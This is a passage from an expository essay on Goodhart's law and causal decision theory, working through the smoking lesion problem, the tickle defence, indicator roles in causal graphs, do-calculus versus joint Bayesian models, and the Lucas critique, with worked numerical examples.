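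|---|---|---|---|
| With the lesion | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Without the lesion | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Smoking is worth 10 to the agent, and cancer is worth −100. A smoker has the lesion with probability 0.8, so their chance of cancer is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. A non-smoker's chance is 0.2. If the agent could set its own smoking from outside, its chance of cancer would be 0.35 whether or not it smoked.

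| Act | Chance of cancer given the act | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.5 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 10 − 35 = −25 |
| Refrain | 0.2 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 0 − 35 = −35 |

An agent following the evidential rule refrains from smoking, while one following the causal rule smokes. Refraining indicates health here because the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An agent that refrains to avoid cancer therefore gives up something worth 10 without becoming healthier, which is causal Goodhart. The evidential agent made this mistake even though it conditioned on its own action, because it treated its choice as evidence about a lesion that the choice cannot change.

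David Lewis, in his 1981 article *Causal Decision Theory*, gave the causal theory a form that bears directly on averaging over hypotheses. He had the agent average over what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. If the hypotheses are $k_1, k_2, \dots$, then

$$\text{causal value of } a = \sum_i P(k_i)\, u(a, k_i)$$

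This formula has the same structure as the posterior-mean agent's rule, which averages what each hypothesis predicts for an act, using weights that don't vary with the act. Lewis noticed that the formula fails with other kinds of hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He has averaged over "pass" and "fail" with fixed weights, but neither hypothesis specifies how passing depends on studying. The average is sound only if the hypotheses include that dependence, so Lewis's theory supports averaging over causal value hypotheses but not over correlational ones.

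### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that the evidential theory, properly applied, also recommends smoking. The lesion has to influence the choice somehow, presumably by giving people an urge to smoke. The urge "screens off" the lesion from the choice, meaning that once an agent notices the urge, its choice provides no further evidence about the lesion. The argument is known as the tickle defence, after the imagined tickle that would reveal the hidden cause.

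Extending the smoking example shows this. Suppose 7 in 8 people with the lesion have the urge, compared with 1 in 8 of those without it. Nine in ten people with the urge smoke, compared with one in ten of those without it. These numbers reproduce the smoking rates in the table. An agent that feels the urge has the lesion with probability 0.875, and its chance of cancer is about 0.54 whether or not it smokes. For an agent that feels no urge, the chance is about 0.16, also regardless of whether it smokes. In both cases smoking has the higher expected value, by 10, so the evidential theory agrees with the causal one.

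Eells's full version replaced the urge with the agent's beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. According to Huttegger, Eells assumed that a common cause can move a rational person to act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act best, and that the person knows this. Jeffrey similarly thought that an act may be evidence about the world when deliberation begins, but that by the end the agent knows the final beliefs and desires it is acting on, so the act provides no further evidence.

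If the agent in the example cannot observe its motives, it has to use the original figures of 0.5 and 0.2, so it refrains. Partial knowledge may not be enough either. Suppose the agent can tell whether it has the urge, but is right only 80% of the time. When it thinks it has the urge, its chance of cancer is about 0.53 if it smokes and 0.28 if it refrains, so it refrains. With these payoffs, it has to be right slightly more than 96% of the time before it smokes under the evidential theory.

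*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, argues that rational agents don't need to know their own desires. Decision theory requires an agent to choose whatever is best according to its actual beliefs and desires, and an agent could do this reliably without being able to report either. The same would be true of a posterior-mean agent whose model of the world left out its own decision rule.

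Ahmed suggests that deliberation would supply the missing knowledge, because the agent learns about its desire as it becomes confident that it will smoke. The commentary replies that this knowledge comes too late. Smoking is still bad news until the agent is certain that it will smoke, and by then the agent has already decided and no longer has a conditional probability for what would follow if it refrained.

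Huttegger is more optimistic about deliberation. On his account, as an agent becomes more confident that it will choose an act, its beliefs about the world change. This changes how good the act looks, which in turn changes the agent's confidence. Brian Skyrms had shown that this process does not reliably make the two theories agree under the assumptions Eells and Jeffrey made. Huttegger drops one of those assumptions and finds that the theories agree much more widely. In his models, they still conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its choice.

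Bas van Fraassen proposed a case of roughly this kind, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers that the agent's real choice is then whether to *try* to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene. That seems right, but it means that how the agent describes its action matters. If it records "the indicator rose" when it only tried to raise it, it may be conditioning on something the hidden cause helped bring about.

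Suppose an agent can observe its own urges perfectly, but it learned from data on other people that show only who smoked and who got cancer. Knowing its own urge to smoke doesn't help, because it needs the chance of cancer given both smoking and the urge, and it can't calculate that from data that leave out people's urges.

The agent in the worked example is in a worse position. It knows why it set $X$ to 5, but nobody in its data raised the indicator for that reason, so even records of everyone's motives would contain no cases like its own. The tickle defence works when the agent already has the right probabilities for every combination of act and motive, but it doesn't explain how a learner could get them.

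Lewis and others raised the more general objection that decision theory should also apply to agents who lack self-knowledge. Howard Sobel added that even when the evidential theory recommends the right act, it does so for the wrong reasons. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober later defended the evidential theory without assuming, as Eells originally had, that a common cause screens off its effects from each other.

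### Ahmed's defence of the evidential theory

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed defends the evidential theory at length, arguing that it never gives obviously bad advice in realistic cases. He uses the tickle defence to dismiss most supposed counterexamples, and admits only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the two players think alike. There the evidential theory recommends cooperating, because a player who cooperates can infer that the other will too. The causal theory recommends defecting, and Ahmed considers neither answer obviously wrong.

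He also has an argument that requires less self-knowledge than the tickle defence does. Suppose that, under the evidential theory, someone should not smoke, and that they know smoking would be worse news than refraining and that if they refrain, it will be for this reason. By refraining, they learn only that they are the sort of person who avoids bad news, which is no evidence about the gene. But then smoking would not be worse news than refraining, which contradicts the initial assumption.

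*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* replies with a modified case. The gene causes a desire so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. An agent who lacks the gene but doesn't know it also doesn't know whether smoking would be bad news *by its own standards*, so Ahmed's first premise is false. Under the evidential theory, this agent should still refrain, since almost everyone who refrains lacks the gene. The commentary argues that a coherent case in which the theory's recommendation is clearly bad damages the theory even if, as Ahmed might object, the case is unrealistic.

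Ahmed argues against causal decision theory in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. In his example, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet. The first bet pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false. The second pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. Suzie can't affect the past, and the first bet is $9 better whether or not P is true, so she should take it according to causal decision theory. But P is false if she takes the first bet, so she loses $1, and true if she takes the second, so she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that following causal decision theory means choosing a sure loss over a sure win.

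A causal theorist can give the answer Sobel gives for Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. If Suzie takes the first bet, the past was one in which P is false, and with that past the second bet would have cost her 10 dollars instead of 1. She did as well as she could in the world she was in. This answer is consistent, but it means she accepts a loss she can foresee with certainty. Causal theorists respond similarly to the fact that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem tend to end up richer, saying that the problem rewards irrational choices. Some add that it may be rational to cultivate beforehand a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is not itself rational.

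Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove the charge, since some rival theories that don't manage the news also recommend taking one box. They support it with a new case instead.

An agent deciding whether to raise an indicator often doesn't need to resolve this dispute. Suppose its hypotheses correctly cover cases in which it sets $X$ itself, and its decision to do so isn't evidence about $Z$. Then $E[V \mid X = 5, \text{I set } X]$ and $E[V \mid do(X = 5)]$ are both 0, and the agent leaves the indicator alone under either theory. The theories disagree only if the choice is still evidence about something the agent can't affect, which depends partly on how the choices in its data were made.

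### Three sources of data

Let $A$ be an action, such as pressing the barometer's button, and let $C$ be the hidden cause, such as air pressure. If nothing else connects the action with value except the action's own effects, then

$$E[V \mid A = a] = \sum_c P(c \mid a)\, E[V \mid a, c]$$

$$E[V \mid do(A = a)] = \sum_c P(c)\, E[V \mid a, c]$$

Conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same result if the action is independent of the hidden cause, $C$, so that $P(c \mid a) = P(c)$. If it isn't, the two can still agree among cases where the agent had the same reasons, $T$. This requires that $C$ influence the action only through those reasons, so that $P(c \mid a, t) = P(c \mid t)$. The tickle defence relies on the same condition.

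Suppose a lodger lives with the dog, and his knee aches whenever the pressure is low. He presses the button on exactly those days, so only 10% of walks after a press are sunny, compared with 90% of other walks. If the dog has only records of the lodger's presses and the weather on its walks, it will conclude that pressing the button brings rain. But if the dog pressed the button regardless of the weather, half of its walks would be sunny, the same as if it never pressed. With records of the lodger's knee, the dog could explain each press, but it would still have no low-pressure day without a press to compare.

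If nobody in the household had ever pressed the button, the dog would have only the records of natural readings to go by.

Now suppose the dog presses the button itself whenever it sees a low reading. Eighteen per cent of its walks after a press are sunny, because a low reading usually means low pressure. If the dog forgets why it pressed, it will again blame the button for the lack of sun. But if it remembers the earlier reading, it can consider only the cases where that reading was low. In those cases, conditioning and intervening give the same answer, because sun follows a press 18% of the time whatever led the dog to press.

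The dog always presses the button after a low reading, so its records can't show what would have happened if it hadn't. To compare the two from experience, it would have to leave the button alone after some low readings. An agent that chooses by an explicit calculation could in principle store every input to its decision, so unlike a person, it would not have to guess at its motives afterwards.

**The agent's own randomized choices.** If the dog tosses a coin to decide whether to press, its presses don't depend on the pressure. Its walks are sunny half the time whether or not it presses. The dog doesn't have to know its motives or record the earlier reading, because neither affects whether it presses.

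| Where the presses come from | Sun after a press, in the records | Sun if the dog pressed regardless | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lodger, whose knee aches at low pressure | 10% | 50% | No |
| The dog, after a low reading it has forgotten | 18% | 50% | No |
| The dog, after a low reading it remembers | 18% | 18% (on days with a low reading) | Yes |
| The dog, following a coin toss | 50% | 50% | Yes |

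The coin helps only if the dog obeys it. Suppose the dog ignores the coin whenever the barometer already reads high, because pressing then seems pointless. Every press now follows a low reading, and the share of sunny walks after a press falls back to 18%.

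## What a value hypothesis must say about causes

The coin helps because it lets the dog estimate the chance of sun under each of its two options, which is all it needs for its decision. A value hypothesis has to supply the same kind of number. For each available action $a$, the hypothesis together with the agent's model of the world must yield

$$E[V \mid do(a)]$$

which is the value to expect if the agent takes action $a$. (If the agent already knows something relevant, such as that the barometer reads low, the expectation should allow for that too.) A posterior-mean agent can use this number as its $V_i(a)$, and its average is then an estimate of what the action will achieve.

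The requirement is fairly weak. A list of the agent's available actions with a value for each is enough, without a causal graph of the whole world or any mention of an indicator. The values can even be wrong in absolute terms. If a hypothesis overstates the value of every action by 100, the averages all rise by the same amount and the agent makes the same choice. But the differences in value between actions have to be right, and a correlational hypothesis contains no information about actions.

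### Effects that bypass the indicator

The requirement is about an action, $do(a)$, rather than a setting of the indicator, $do(X = x)$. Setting the indicator is an idealized act that changes $X$ and affects everything else only through $X$. Pressing the button on the barometer comes close to this, but most actions do not.

For example, many observational studies of body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, have estimated that obesity strongly raises mortality. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) argue that these studies violate consistency, a condition for meaningful causal inference, because they do not specify which interventions on BMI they are comparing. Roughly, consistency requires that a person with a BMI of 25 has the same outcome they would have had if somebody had set their BMI to 25. But a person can reach 25 by exercising, eating less,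 having surgery or taking up smoking, and there is no reason to expect the same lifespan from all of these. The mortality that would result from a BMI of 25 is therefore not a definite quantity, though the mortality that would result from walking an hour a day comes close to being one.

In the simplest case, the expected value of an action has two parts:

$$E[V \mid do(a)] = \beta\, E[X \mid do(a)] + s(a)$$

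Here $\beta$ is the amount of value that each unit of the indicator produces, and $s(a)$ is the action's effect on value by other routes. Suppose each kilogram lost adds 0.1 to a person's health score, and a walking programme and a pill both take off 10 kilograms. The weight loss adds 1 in both cases. If walking also strengthens the heart, adding 0.5, and the pill damages it, subtracting 1.5, the walking programme is worth 1.5 in total and the pill −0.5. An agent that knew only the correct value of $\beta$ would rate them equally.

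People who record only the indicator won't discover $s(a)$. In *Challenging assumptions in obesity research*, Sturgiss complains that clinical trials still use weight loss as a primary outcome and rarely consider quality of life or adverse events.

### Five roles for an indicator

The part of an action's effect that runs through the indicator depends on how the indicator is related to value. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from a parent to its child, and two children of the same parent are siblings. An indicator can be a parent, child, or sibling of value, or it can be related to value in one of two other ways.

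| Role of the indicator | Graph | Example | What setting X does to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of value (parent) | X → V | Hours of sleep, as an indicator of concentration the next day | Changes it |
| Part of value | V is a sum, or some other function, of X and other parts | Being able to read, as part of what pupils should learn | Changes it by definition |
| Effect of value (child) | V → X | A test score, as an indicator of learning | Nothing |
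| Sibling of value | X ← C → V | A barometer reading, as an indicator of sun | Nothing |
| Correlate through selection | X → S ← V, with data only on cases that passed the selection S | A bad location, as an indicator of good food among restaurants that have survived | Nothing |

One indicator can have several roles at once. The farmer's sprinkler is both a cause of the slippery pavement and its sibling, since the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, which also makes the pavement slippery. The observed correlation combines these two connections.

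When an indicator is part of value, changing the indicator directly changes value. If being able to read is part of what pupils should learn, a pupil who learns to read has learned more. The reading *score* is only an effect of that ability, though the two are easy to confuse. The variables in Armstrong's models are parts of value in this sense, which is why his agent could safely raise them.

Even when a feature is part of value, its observed correlation with value can give the wrong estimate of how much changing it would change value. Suppose value is the sum of two parts, $V = X_1 + X_2$. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5 because good teaching improves both. Among cases the agent hasn't changed, a one-unit difference in $X_1$ goes with an average difference of 1.5 in value, because $X_2$ tends to be higher too. An agent that raises $X_1$ by one unit without improving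 teaching adds only 1 to value.

The least familiar correlates arise through selection. Suppose half of all new restaurants have good food and, independently, half have a good location. Restaurants with neither soon close. Among those still open, every restaurant in a bad location has good food, but only half of those in good locations do. An agent that relied on this correlation to get better food might move a restaurant to a back street. The food would stay the same, and if the restaurant had survived only because of its location, it would close.

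A diner choosing among established restaurants can still use the correlation between location and food quality, so the case passes Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart. But the correlation holds only within that selected group, so location is no guide to the food at restaurants that opened this week. An untouched barometer reading, by contrast, remains good evidence on any new day.

Manheim and Garrabrant construct a correlation of this kind in a model of Campbell's law, the principle that people corrupt an indicator more the more others use it for decisions. A regulator selects states of the world with a high metric, $M_R = G_R + N$, where $G_R$ is the regulator's goal and $N$ is noise. Somebody with a different goal, $G_A$, uses the metric $M_A = G_A \cdot N$. If $N$ averages zero and is independent of both goals, then

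$$\mathrm{Cov}(G_A, M_A) = E[N]\,\mathrm{Var}(G_A) = 0$$

so across all states this second metric doesn't correlate with the goal it is supposed to serve. But the states that the regulator selects have above-average noise. Among them $E[N]$ is positive, and so is the covariance. By favouring states with a high $M_A$ beforehand, the second party can turn the regulator's selection to its own ends.

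### Where the action enters the graph

Two agents that want to raise the same indicator may get different results because they act on different parts of the causal graph. Manheim and Garrabrant's three patterns of intervention, described earlier, sort cases by where the agent acts, and each pattern fits some roles better than others.

A shared cause intervention is possible when the indicator and value have a common cause. An intermediary intervention requires value to affect the indicator through at least one intermediate step, such as a pupil's answer sheet.

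An agent can set any indicator directly, but Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation only when it affects no other variable. Their definition excludes setting an indicator that is a cause or a part of value, which may be the best thing to do. Their three patterns therefore list ways an intervention can break a correlation, not all possible interventions.

They also model what happens when an indicator has a cause that did not vary in the data. Their example is the story, possibly apocryphal, of British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. At first the number of dead cobras reflected how many cobras people had hunted. Then some people began breeding them for the reward. Breeding had always been a possible cause of dead cobras, but the records contained no trace of it while nobody did it. An agent that looks for the easiest way to raise an indicator is likely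 to find such causes.

A mistaken graph can also do harm without any intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who believes that a metric is directly linked to the goal when both depend on a shared cause. Selecting by the metric works as long as the shared cause varies, but among cases where that cause is the same, the metric carries no information about the goal. For instance, when air pressure is high, the chance of sun is 90% whatever the barometer reads. They classify this as a worse case of regressional or extremal Goodhart, because the regulator only selects.

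A system that learns from data often acts on features connected with both the metric and the goal, rather than setting either directly. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi study models of this kind, some with hidden variables, and conclude that a learner that ignores the causal structure can end up with a metric misaligned with the goal.

### The causal graph and the do-operator

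Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, use an example to show how an agent can calculate $E[V \mid do(a)]$ from a graph and a set of observations. In the example, people with headaches decide for themselves how much aspirin to take. A survey records the initial severity of each headache ($Z$), the dose of aspirin ($T$) and how long the headache lasted ($Y$). Here the value is a short headache and the indicator is the dose.

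Severity influences the dose, and both influence the duration. In their model,

$$T = Z^a\,\varepsilon_T \qquad Y = \frac{Z^b}{T^c}\,\varepsilon_Y$$

where severity and the two noise terms are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms have normal distributions. The number $a$ reflects how strongly people respond to a severe headache by taking more aspirin, $b$ how much longer severe headaches last, and $c$ how well aspirin works.

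Someone who simply compares people who took different doses will find that the average duration is proportional to $t^s$, where

$$s = \frac{ab\,\sigma_Z^2}{a^2\sigma_Z^2 + \sigma_T^2} - c$$

and $\sigma_Z^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the variances of the logarithms of $Z$ and $\varepsilon_T$. The fraction comes from severity, and $-c$ is the effect of the aspirin. With the numbers that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use for an illustration ($a = 1.5$, $b = 2.68$, $c = 1$, $\sigma_Z = 0.15$, $\sigma_T = 0.07$), $s$ is about 0.63. A dose that is 10% higher then goes with a headache that is about 6% longer, even though the aspirin works. If it did nothing at all ($c = 0$), the same difference in dose would go with a headache about 17% longer.

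The calculation with a causal graph has three steps. The first is to write the joint distribution as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents:

$$p(z, t, y) = p(z)\; p(t \mid z)\; p(y \mid t, z)$$

Next, replace the factor for the variable that the agent will set, and leave the others as they are. If the agent assigns doses without regard to severity, $p(t \mid z)$ gives way to a new rule $q(t)$:

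$$q(z, t, y) = p(z)\; q(t)\; p(y \mid t, z)$$

Finally, calculate the average duration in the new distribution. For a fixed dose $t$ this is

$$E[Y \mid do(T = t)] = \int p(z)\, E[Y \mid t, z]\, dz = K\, t^{-c}$$

where the constant $K$ depends on $b$, on the mean $\mu_Z$ and variance $\sigma_Z^2$ of the logarithm of severity, and on $\sigma_Y^2$, the variance of the logarithm of $\varepsilon_Y$. Only the factor $t^{-c}$ depends on the dose. With $c = 1$, assigning people 10% more aspirin shortens their headaches by about 9%.

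The new rule can still depend on severity. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider a health department that recommends higher doses. People would still take more for a bad headache than for a mild one, so the recommendation would replace $p(t \mid z)$ with another rule that depends on $z$. If everyone took 10% more than they otherwise would, headaches would again get 9% shorter on average, but people who took more aspirin would still have longer headaches than people who took less. Many real actions similarly change how an indicator depends on its causes without removing that dependence.

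### One probability model of two worlds

The same answer can come from ordinary probability, with no $do$ symbol. The method is to build a single model that covers both the world in which people collected the data and the world as it would be after the action. Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, give a recipe, which looks like this for the aspirin example:

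1. Draw the graph for the observed cases, with severity pointing to dose and duration, and dose pointing to duration.
2. Give each variable its own parameters, which govern how it depends on its parents. Severity has $\mu_Z$ and $\sigma_Z$, dose has $a$ and $\sigma_T$, and duration has $b$, $c$ and $\sigma_Y$.
3. Draw a second copy of the graph for the altered world, with variables $Z^*$, $T^*$ and $Y^*$. Delete the arrow into $T^*$ and fix it at the chosen dose $t^*$.
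4. Use the same parameters in both copies, except for those of the dose.

The rest is Bayes' rule. The survey data $D$ give a posterior distribution over the parameters, which are together called $\theta$. The expected duration in the altered world is the average over that distribution:

$$E[Y^* \mid D] = \int E[Y^* \mid \theta, t^*]\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta$$

For each $\theta$, the first term inside the integral is the same formula that the do-operator gave.

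This is the posterior-mean agent's rule with an integral in place of a sum. Each setting of $\theta$ is a causal value hypothesis, weighted by its probability given the data. Passive data can now improve the agent's decisions, because the parameters it learns from observation still apply after it intervenes.

A joint model should share only the parameters that stay the same when the agent intervenes. The agent in the earlier worked example took the slope of 0.5 from untouched cases and used it for cases in which it had set the indicator itself, where that slope no longer holds. If it had instead shared the distribution of the hidden cause and the way value depends on that cause, it would have predicted a value of 0 however it set the indicator.

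### The dispute between Pearl and Gelman

Judea Pearl and the statistician Andrew Gelman have argued for years about whether causal questions need a special language. In his review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, Gelman (2019) agreed with them that statisticians often concentrate on numbers and neglect where their assumptions come from. But he doubted that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct, and he was baffled that Pearl, as he saw it, complicates statistical problems by wrapping them in a causal structure.

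Pearl (2019), in *Can causal inference be done in statistical vocabulary?*, replied that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". He regards this as a mathematical fact. He challenged Gelman's readers to solve one toy problem from beginning to end, and suggested Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses in every subgroup.

Lattimore and Rohde published solutions to this problem later that year. In their example, there are two treatments (here A and B), a good or bad outcome, and a third variable $Z$ that is either 0 or 1:

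| | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Z = 1 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Everyone | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

B does better in each group but slightly worse overall. Which treatment should everybody get?

Suppose $Z$ is the patient's condition before treatment, with $Z = 1$ for patients who are fairly well, so that it influences both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors gave B mostly to the sicker patients, so we should compare the treatments within each group and average the results, weighting each group by its size. This gives a 44% chance of a good outcome if everyone gets A and 64% if everyone gets B.

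Now suppose that $Z$ is the patient's blood pressure after treatment, with 1 for normal. The treatment then influences $Z$. Most patients who took B ended up with $Z = 0$, which is part of B's effect. The overall figures are therefore the right ones to use, and A is slightly better, by 56% to 54%. The same table supports opposite advice depending on the graph, and it doesn't show which graph is correct.

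Lattimore and Rohde solved both versions with Pearl's rules and with a joint model. In the first version, the joint model gave 44% and 63%. These figures differ slightly from the results under Pearl's rules because of the prior, and the difference would shrink with more data.

Pearl is right that the distribution of the observed variables does not contain the answer. But the joint model also goes beyond that distribution, because it has extra variables for the altered world. Pearl accepts such additions. He regards the "potential outcomes" that many statisticians use as enriching statistical language. These give each person a separate outcome for each possible treatment. Gelman insists that he has never denied the need for causal identification, which means showing that the assumptions and data together determine the effect.

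Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mostly about words, because Pearl often uses "statistical" to mean only associations among observed variables. That seems right. Both methods require an assumption about which mechanisms will stay the same when the agent acts. Someone using the do-operator makes it by choosing the direction of the arrows, while someone using a joint model makes it by choosing which parameters are shared.

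The choice of method still has practical consequences. The graphs X → V and V → X can describe any joint distribution of two variables equally well, so either works for a purely descriptive model. The choice of graph matters under the do-operator, because intervening on the indicator X can change the value V only in X → V. Whether data can show which graph to use is a separate question. A joint model requires people to state what carries over to the intervention, but it is more cumbersome. In *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), Lattimore and Rohde add that it can also take more computation. It may still yield useful bounds on an effect that the data do not determine, although the answer will always depend partly on the prior.

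Neither method protects a modeller who holds the wrong thing fixed. Suppose the aspirin survey had also measured prostaglandins, chemicals through which aspirin has much of its effect, after people took their tablets. A modeller who treated this measurement as a background variable like severity would keep its distribution the same in the altered world, and so block the main route by which aspirin works. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also describe a hidden common cause. People may have chosen their dose partly because they had a fever, and fever may indicate a type of headache on which aspirin works differently. A model that leaves out fever can give a badly misleading answer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that anything measured after the dose was chosen can't have influenced that choice, which helps a modeller avoid the mistake with prostaglandins but not the one with fever.

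### Utility over outcomes and utility over indicators

One might object that a value hypothesis needs no causal content at all. In decision theory, utility functions apply to complete outcomes, and a separate model of the world specifies how likely each outcome is under each action:

$$E[V \mid do(a)] = \sum_\omega P(\omega \mid do(a))\; U(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is a complete outcome and $U(\omega)$ is its value. All the causal knowledge is in $P(\omega \mid do(a))$. Dewey's proposed pool of utility functions is compatible with this picture, since an agent can be uncertain about what is valuable without being uncertain about causes.

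The objection is correct when the hypotheses are about complete outcomes. If the dog's hypothesis is that a sunny walk is worth 1 and a rainy one is worth 0, the hypothesis doesn't need to include barometers. The dog's world model should include the fact that the button doesn't affect the weather. This is why the minimum requirement applies to the hypothesis and the world model together. An outcome also has to include its history wherever history matters, as it does for people who think a prize is worth having only if the winner earned it.

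But this doesn't help an agent whose hypotheses are about indicators. Such an agent calculates

$$\sum_x P(x \mid do(a))\; m(x)$$

where $m(x)$ is the average value that goes with an observed $x$. Suppose that its world model is perfect. In the worked example, it would then correctly predict that a certain action sets the indicator to 5 and leaves the hidden cause alone. But the hypothesis $m(x) = 0.5x$ takes only the indicator as input, so the agent still expects a value of 2.5. In general, the calculation is guaranteed to be right only if value averages $m(x)$ when the *action* produces $x$, for every $x$ the action might produce. This is a causal assumption, and a world model that does not include value cannot check it.

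The number 0.5 reflects both a judgement about what is valuable and how high readings usually come about. The test for this is whether two cases that are alike in everything the hypothesis mentions could still differ in value. If they could, the hypothesis averages over those differences, and the average may change when the agent acts. A school might replace the test score with a record of every score, attendance mark and piece of homework over twelve years. Two pupils with identical records could still have learned different amounts, so this much longer description still describes only indicators.

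An agent that switches to hypotheses about outcomes still needs causal knowledge to learn. If value is what pupils know, the agent must infer their knowledge from their scores, which requires a model of how knowledge and other factors produce scores. With that model, it can also predict that changing the answers will raise the scores without changing what pupils know.

A mixed pool is only a partial improvement. Suppose the agent in the worked example gives a weight of 0.9 to a hypothesis about outcomes, which correctly implies that setting the indicator achieves nothing, and 0.1 to the old hypothesis with a slope of 0.5. The average slope is 0.05, so the agent sets the indicator to 0.5 and loses 0.0125. The loss is tiny because each further unit carries a larger penalty than the last. If interfering with the indicator carried almost no penalty, even this small weight would lead the agent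 to interfere a lot.

### Causal links at extreme values

Even when an agent knows that an indicator causes value, raising the indicator without limit may not be safe. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the relation between height and wind speed. A taller windmill usually gets more wind because height affects wind speed, but the relation changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the flow of air. A builder who had learned the relation perfectly near the ground would mispredict wind speeds above that layer.

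A causal hypothesis can be accurate for small settings and wrong for large ones even when the relation changes gradually. Suppose value is $V = x - x^2/100$ when the agent sets the indicator to $x$, and the agent has only tried settings from 0 to 5. The straight line $V = x$ is off by at most 0.25 in that range, so it looks like a good causal hypothesis. If the agent relies on it and sets $x = 100$, it expects a value of 100 and gets 0. The best setting is 50, which yields 25. Since the minimum requirement covers every available action, an agent that can make large changes needs hypotheses that are accurate for those changes too.

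Selection can fail at extremes too, even when the goal is a component of the metric. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse metrics of the form $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy, and ask what happens to $G$ when $M$ is very high. If $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normal and $G$ varies more, the correlation between $G$ and $M$ shrinks towards zero among the highest cases. They call this outcome benign because $G$ still rises with $M$.

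In their other example, the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so very large values are not especially rare. The discrepancy also tends to be large when the goal is small. A huge metric then almost always comes from a huge discrepancy, which tends to occur with a tiny goal. For example, with a shape parameter of 3 and a scale parameter of 1, the goal averages about 0.0025 when the metric exceeds 20. Selecting hard enough on the metric drives the goal towards its minimum.

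Averaging has a better chance against extreme values than against causal Goodhart, because hypotheses that agree about small changes may disagree about large ones. Suppose the agent with experience up to 5 gives equal weight to the straight line and to the true curve, and can set the indicator as high as 200. It would choose 200 if it used the straight line alone, and get −200. The average of the two hypotheses peaks at 100 because the true curve bends downward, so the agent stops there and gets 0, which is still less than the 25 it could have had.

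## Whether good decisions require a causal model

An agent could meet the minimum requirement with a memorized list of its actions and the value each one produces. Some economists and computer scientists have argued that good decisions require more, or that anyone who reliably makes them must already have causal knowledge, even if they don't call it that.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized the way other economists used statistical models to compare policies. They forecast the effects of new policies using relations estimated from past data, such as the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. But people's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect. When the policy changes, people decide differently, and the relations estimated from their earlier decisions may change too.

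Suppose unemployment ($u$) is 5% when inflation ($\pi$) is at the level people expected ($\pi^e$), and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Under the old policy, inflation varies around 2% and people expect 2%. Data from this period fit the line $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$, which suggests that raising inflation to 4% would lower unemployment from 5% to 4%. A central bank that raises inflation to 4% once, without warning, gets 4% unemployment. But if it makes 4% its regular policy, people come to expect it and unemployment returns to 5%. New data then fit $u = 7 - 0.5\pi$.

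The 5 and the 0.5 in the first equation are the same under both policies, but the 6 in the fitted line depended on people expecting 2%. To evaluate a policy, economists therefore need parameters that stay fixed when policy changes and an account of how expectations respond. Inflation does affect unemployment in this example, so the mistake isn't confusing correlation with causation. A hypothesis could be right about a single surprise but wrong about a lasting policy. The action in $E[V \mid do(a)]$ therefore has to include both the policy the agent will follow and what other people will know about it.

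The critique shows that an estimated relation may not hold after a policy changes, but not that every such relation fails or that a policymaker needs a model of everybody's decisions. A policymaker might have records from many countries that adopted different inflation policies for reasons unrelated to unemployment. In this example, unemployment would average 5% under every policy, which is enough to reject the policy of 4% inflation.

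Goodhart made his remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, a year before Lucas's article. He said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He later named Goodhart (1984) as the best source for the remark. In a recollection that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line. He would have expected the oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 to weaken monetary relationships somewhat, but the relationships that the authorities had chosen as targets seemed to break down the most.

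Lucas's argument describes one way that control can break a statistical relationship. Goodhart's comparison suggests that control was to blame, but officials may have chosen targets whose relationships had looked unusually stable. Some of those relationships would have turned out less stable anyway, as in regressional Goodhart.

### Gaming and improvement

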